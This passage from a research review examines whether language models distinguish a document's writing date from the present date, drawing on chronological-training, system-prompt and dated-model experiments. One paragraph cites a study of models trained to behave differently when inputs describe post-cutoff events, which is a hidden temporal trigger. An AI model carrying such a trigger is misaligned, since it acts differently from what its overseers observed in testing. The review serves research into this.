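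Varying the dates at random is also risky, because a model that learns to accept any date will accept a wrong one. OLMo 2 1B gave the year as 2223 when its prompt supplied that year. Documents in the context provide a partial check. If the date line reads 1 January 1970 and the user has attached an invoice from November 2026, the clock is much more likely to be wrong than the invoice.

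## When do the two skills become hard to tell apart?

When training data is shuffled, the text used in a training step is independent of when the step happens. A developer breaks this independence by training on texts in the order people wrote them, on conversations that begin with the day's date, or on tasks with live search results and calendars. The newest text available to the model then usually comes from the present, so the model can often use one skill to infer both when a text was written and what the present date is.

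### Training on text in date order

Suppose a developer trains a model on web pages from 2013 to 2025, one month at a time. The position of a training step in the run, c, then almost fixes the writing date w of its texts, so

I(next; c | context) ≈ I(next; w | context)

A record of how far the run had got would be worth about as much as a date label on every text.

But a model gets much of this benefit without any such record, because each update pulls its predictions towards the latest batch. Let q be the probability the model gives to some word, and let x be the word's actual share in the latest batch. A simplified update is

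q_new = (1 − η)·q_old + η·x

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A batch from k updates ago then has a weight of η(1 − η)^k. If η is 0.01, the latest 69 batches account for half of q. This rule always favours the latest period, but nothing in it represents a date. Zhao and Zhu's invented biographies worked the same way: in chronological order, a model could do well by repeating each person's latest employer.

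In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) found this kind of recency bias in a much larger experiment. They trained a model with six billion weights on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, and saved a finished version for each year. They compared it with a model of the same design trained on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024, testing both on about 7,000 changing facts, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets in a given year.

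Each version of the chronological model did best on the year just before its cutoff. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020, and its accuracy fell almost to chance for 2024, even though its training data included that year. The chronological model forgot some older facts, but the two models did about equally well on general language tests.

Every question states a year, so these results show which facts a model knows best, rather than which year it treats as current. Fabre and colleagues also tried the undated questions that Zhao and colleagues used to find Llama 2's default year, but nearly every model scored between 1.5 and 10 out of 100, too low to reveal a difference.

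Developers who keep updating a model often mix in older text to prevent forgetting, and the proportions determine how strongly training favours the latest period. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, updated models month by month on 114 web crawls from 2013 to 2024. If a share α of the text in month t is new and the rest comes equally from the earlier months, each earlier month supplies

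(1 − α) / (t − 1)

If α is one half in month 101, the current month supplies 50 per cent of the text and each earlier month supplies 0.5 per cent. A text is then a hundred times as likely to come from the current month as from any particular earlier one. If α = 1/t, all months are equally likely, so assuming that a text comes from the latest one gives no advantage.

Models trained only on new text forgot much of the older crawls, while models trained on equal shares of each crawl did significantly worse on the newest. Models trained with a fixed share of old text and an adjusted learning rate nearly matched models retrained from scratch every two years, using less than half the computation.

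New crawls also contain plenty of old text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued training six open models on web pages collected after each model's cutoff. Only 30 to 40 per cent of the addresses were new; the crawler had visited the rest before. On questions about daily news, five of the six models improved for events after their cutoff, with larger gains for more recent events. The same five also improved for events before the cutoff, probably because the old pages refreshed what they had already learned. The average gains were small, at 0.043 for events after the cutoff and 0.027 for events before it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

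Training on text in date order could in principle give a model something closer to knowledge of the present date. A model that had learned "it is 2019" would have to unlearn it when training reached text from 2020. But the rule "the present is slightly later than the newest events in memory" would stay correct throughout the run, so gradient descent might come to favour it.

To follow that rule, the model would have to distinguish its newest knowledge from the rest. *Fresh in memory* showed that a model's activations can encode this distinction when the model is trained in stages. The paper also suggests that training might reward encoding it when texts on the same topic appear close together in the run, because recently learned information then predicts the next text better than older information does.

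However, the signal follows the order of training rather than the calendar. Retraining on one of the earlier groups of names moved that group to the "most recent" end of the scale. Repeating pages from 2014 at the end of a training run might therefore make 2014 look like the newest period. The rule would also add the wrong interval, because it would be based on the gap between one batch and the next, perhaps a month, while people use a model for a year or more after its cutoff.

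So far, the experiments show only a recency bias. A model with that bias could still estimate the date nearly correctly if its developer updated the weights every night with that day's news and released the new version each morning. If the updates stopped for a year, the model's estimate would be a year out of date.

### Conversations that carry their own date

The two skills are hard to tell apart in a live conversation because it is a document being written now, so estimating its date also gives the present date. Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations from 2024 to 2026, each with its true date in the system prompt. The next word after "The latest iPhone is the" depends on when the conversation took place, so training rewards reading the date in the prompt. If the developer leaves the date out, training rewards estimating it from the wording, as with any other undated document.

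In either case, the conversation's writing date is also the present date within it. The loss therefore can't show which of the two the model has learned to represent, just as headlines couldn't separate the writing date from the subject date. Testing the model on conversations that contain older documents can show the difference. If a user in March 2026 pastes a letter from 1995 and the assistant's reply treats it as old, the model must distinguish the letter's date from the user's to predict that reply.

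Van Adrichem and colleagues' experiment with system prompts shows that a model can learn to use a date line even when training hardly requires it. Every training example for one version of OLMo 2 1B included the line "The current year is 2023", so the model could have ignored the line and learned to assume 2023. But when the researchers put other years in the line, this version's stated year was wrong by 0.45 years on average, compared with 6.82 years for a version trained without the line. The second version already stated the exact year about half the time, so the extra training probably strengthened an existing tendency to copy the year from the context.

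The example conversations used to turn a model into an assistant can also be older than the rest of its knowledge. Öncel and colleagues continued training OLMo 2 7B on pages crawled up to June 2025, then turned it into an assistant with Tulu 3, a public collection of conversations. The model largely retained the newly learned facts. But the versions of Tulu 3 used for the original OLMo 2 assistants had taught them to give the year as 2023, so the updated model might answer questions about events in 2025 and still give the year as 2023. Öncel and colleagues did not ask it for the year.

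### Rewards for reading the date

Reinforcement learning scores a whole answer or action, so a model can lose its reward because of one wrong date. Suppose a model has to book a meeting for next Tuesday using a calendar. If it uses a date for today that is a week too early, it books the wrong day and gets no reward.

The model has to find the right date in the context, such as in a date line, the newest email, a file's timestamp or a search result. Training strengthens whatever computations pick it out. This skill is closer to knowing the present date than anything next-token training rewards, because the model must decide which of several dates applies to its own actions. But it still depends on reading the context, so it fails if the software removes every sign of the date.

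How much training rewards reading the date depends on the tasks. Suppose a run lasts from 1 March to 8 June 2026, which is 100 days. A model that always assumes 2026 gets every question about the year right without reading the date. If a task depends on the exact day, a fixed guess is right on only one day in a hundred, so nearly all the reward depends on reading the date. A model trained only on questions about the year would do well until January 2027 and then fail.

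Developers may also save search results and reuse them, so that the correct answers don't change during training. Training then rewards the model for giving the date the results were saved. A model that correctly inferred a later date from other evidence could lose reward.

*Memory-T1* (2025) uses rewards to train a model to handle dates when answering questions from a store of past conversations. The model gets one reward for a correct answer, another for citing the right conversations, and a third for choosing conversations with plenty of evidence from the period the question is about. The third reward addresses a common mistake, in which the model picks a conversation from the right period but relies on a similar remark in it that refers to the wrong time.

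This teaches a model to distinguish when people spoke from the time they were speaking about. However, the conversations are stored, so the reward depends on dates in a record, and the model does not have to find today's date with live tools. There seems to be little published evidence on how often models lose reward for getting the present date wrong when they train with live search, files or calendars.

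### Models with a cutoff in every year

Researchers in finance have trained series of similar models whose data ends in different years, and these models could help separate the two skills. The researchers built them to test forecasts. A model trained on text from 2023 can't be tested fairly on forecasting share prices in 2021, because its training data may include what happened.

In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and learned from about 100 billion tokens. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, which guarantees that no page is newer than the cutoff. But a page collected in 2015 may have been online since the 1990s, so the writing dates in each model's data span many years.

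They also made about 60,000 questions and answers from each year's pages to train assistant versions. A recent model wrote these, so they could have included knowledge from after that year. To prevent this, they kept only those in which every word came from the source page or a list of common function words.

He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built ChronoGPT differently in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*. They trained one model on text from before 2000, then continued training it on each later year in turn, saving a version every year until 2024. They built a second series, ChronoBERT, the same way, but its models fill in a missing word using the text on both sides. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes assistant versions of ChronoGPT, also trained only on text available by each cutoff.

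Suppose a researcher runs all twelve DatedGPT models on the same day in December 2026 and asks each what year it is. The present date is the same for all of them, so a model that tracked it would answer 2026 regardless of its cutoff. A default year learned from the training data should instead rise with the cutoff c, roughly as

default year ≈ c − k

where k allows for the thin coverage of the last months. The researcher could also ask each model to date the Moon-landing article. All twelve cutoffs fall after 2009, so the estimated writing date should stay near 2009. If it rose with the cutoff too, the models would be confusing the article's date with their own default year.

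This would be a better comparison than the 13 base models in van Adrichem and colleagues' study, which came from several developers and had cutoffs that fell in only two years. Yan and colleagues report neither measurement, but they did measure perplexity on company news headlines from each quarter. For the model with data up to 2020, perplexity began to rise at about the cutoff and kept rising, and the other models showed the same pattern. This confirms when each model's data ends, but it doesn't show which year the model treats as current.

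He et al. came closer with a test about American presidents. They gave each ChronoBERT model a sentence about the president inaugurated after a particular election, with the name left out. If the inauguration came after a model's cutoff, the model had to guess. The table shows how often it named the president who was in office when its data ended.

| Election in the sentence | Models with data ending before the inauguration | Models naming the president in office at their cutoff |
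|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 18 | 12 |
| 2020 | 22 | 20 |
| 2024 | 26 | 7 |

The result for 2020 looks like clear evidence of a default present. The guess changed from Bush to Obama in the 2009 model and from Obama to Trump in the 2017 model, matching the changes in the presidency. But when the sentence named the 2024 election, many of the same models answered Wilson, Monroe or Washington, so the preference for the latest president is real but fragile. He and colleagues conclude that the models favour either a recent president or a historically notable one when they can't know the answer.

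### When a response only seems to follow the calendar

A model can respond to text that looks newer than its training data without knowing today's date. Price and colleagues (2024) studied models trained to behave differently when their input described events from after their training data. Such a model could appear to track the current date, because people mention more of these later events as time passes.

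Suppose 5 per cent of prompts contain news from after the cutoff in a model's first month of use, and 40 per cent do a year later. If the model gives some unusual response to 90 per cent of prompts with such news and to 1 per cent of the others, the overall rate rises from about 5 per cent to about 37 per cent. A chart of the rate against the date would suggest that the model knows time is passing, although its weights have not changed. In the notation used earlier,

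I(response; calendar) > 0, but I(response; calendar | context) = 0

A researcher can check this by saving the first month's prompts and rerunning them a year later with the same date line. The rate should return to about 5 per cent.

The model might also be responding to the style of a period instead of to new events. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested scores meant to show whether a document was in a model's training data. The scores depend on the probability the model assigns to the document's least likely words. On statements and minutes from the US central bank, the scores mostly sorted documents by era and type. For OLMo 2, the researchers could search the training data directly, and among documents of the same year and type, the main score did not separate those in the data from those that were not.

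The search also placed the end of OLMo 2's central-bank documents at 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's official cutoff. So a text written before a model's cutoff can still be new to the model.

Stated dates can mislead researchers too. In another test, Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in a particular quarter was above or below 2 per cent. They scored each model by how often it rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so a model with no information should score 0.5. A ChronoGPT model with data up to 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, which it couldn't have read about. DatedGPT models that could not know the answers scored 0.79 on the direction of 31 interest-rate changes.

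Arunkumar and colleagues attribute the result for growth to assumptions about dates and eras, but say they don't know what produced the result for interest rates. Evidently, a model's answers can change with the date, and even be right more often than chance, without any knowledge of that date's events. Researchers testing for awareness of the date therefore need to compare a model with models that can't have the relevant knowledge.

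### Tests that would separate the skills

The clearest way to tell the two skills apart is to use a document whose date conflicts with today's. The table lists three ways a model might work and what it would answer in each case when asked for today's date. It assumes a training cutoff of June 2026. In the third test, the researcher also asks for the document's date.

| Test | Treats the document's date as today's | Copies a stated date, otherwise uses its default year | Estimates the present from all the evidence |
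|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 article, prompt gives December 2026 | 2009 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| November 2026 article, prompt gives March 2010 | November 2026 | March 2010 | November 2026 or later |
| 2009 article, no stated date, ask for both dates | 2009 for both | 2009 for the article, default year for today | 2009 for the article, after June 2026 for today |
| Report of events after the cutoff, with all explicit dates removed | Its estimate of when the report was written | Default year | That estimate or later |
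| Replace internal writing-date features of a 2009 article with those of a 1989 one | Moves towards 1989 | Does not move | Does not move |

Researchers need both of the first two tests. A model that copies the stated date gives the same answer as one that weighs all the evidence when the article is old and the stated date is late. If the article is new and the stated date is early, copying gives an impossible answer, because nobody could paste a November 2026 article in March 2010. A model might also treat the article as fiction or the date as a test, as Gemini 3 Pro did with real search results, so researchers should also check whether the model believes the material is genuine.

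No published study appears to have run this crossed design in full. Ahmed and colleagues paired an old document with an early and a late stated date, but they scored the answers to factual questions and did not ask the model when the document was written or what the present date was.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ExAnte*, tested whether models told to assume an earlier date still used later knowledge. Some prompts told a model to assume that it was September 2022 and asked for a company's share price a year later. After checking that the model remembered the real price, the researchers counted a forecast as leaked if it missed that price by less than 3 per cent of the price on the stated date. GPT-4o leaked in 87 per cent of cases. When the prompt also told it to use no later information, the rate fell to 7 per cent. However, the average gap between its forecasts and those of human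 analysts grew from 72 to 491 dollars, so some of the improvement came from much less plausible forecasts.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked for the exact dates of surprising events that came after the stated date. GPT-4o gave the event's real date 67 per cent of the time when the stated date was a week earlier, 34 per cent when it was a month earlier, and 12 per cent when it was a year earlier. The stated date clearly affected the answers. But these prompts asked the models to pretend, and a historian told to imagine that it is 1914 may also reveal knowledge of 1918. The failures show that the models struggled to ignore what they knew, but not what they would have said if asked for the present date.

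No published study seems to have asked a model separately for a document's date and today's date across a set of undated texts. For later events without explicit dates, the closest result is the event test on OLMo 2, but it used sentence openings rather than reports and measured verb tense rather than a stated date.

Van Adrichem and colleagues came closest to running the last test in the table when they swapped year features in OLMo 2, but they checked only whether the verb tense changed, not whether the stated year did. Those features also represent a year named in the sentence, so to run the test, researchers would first have to find features that change with a text's writing date even when its subject stays the same.
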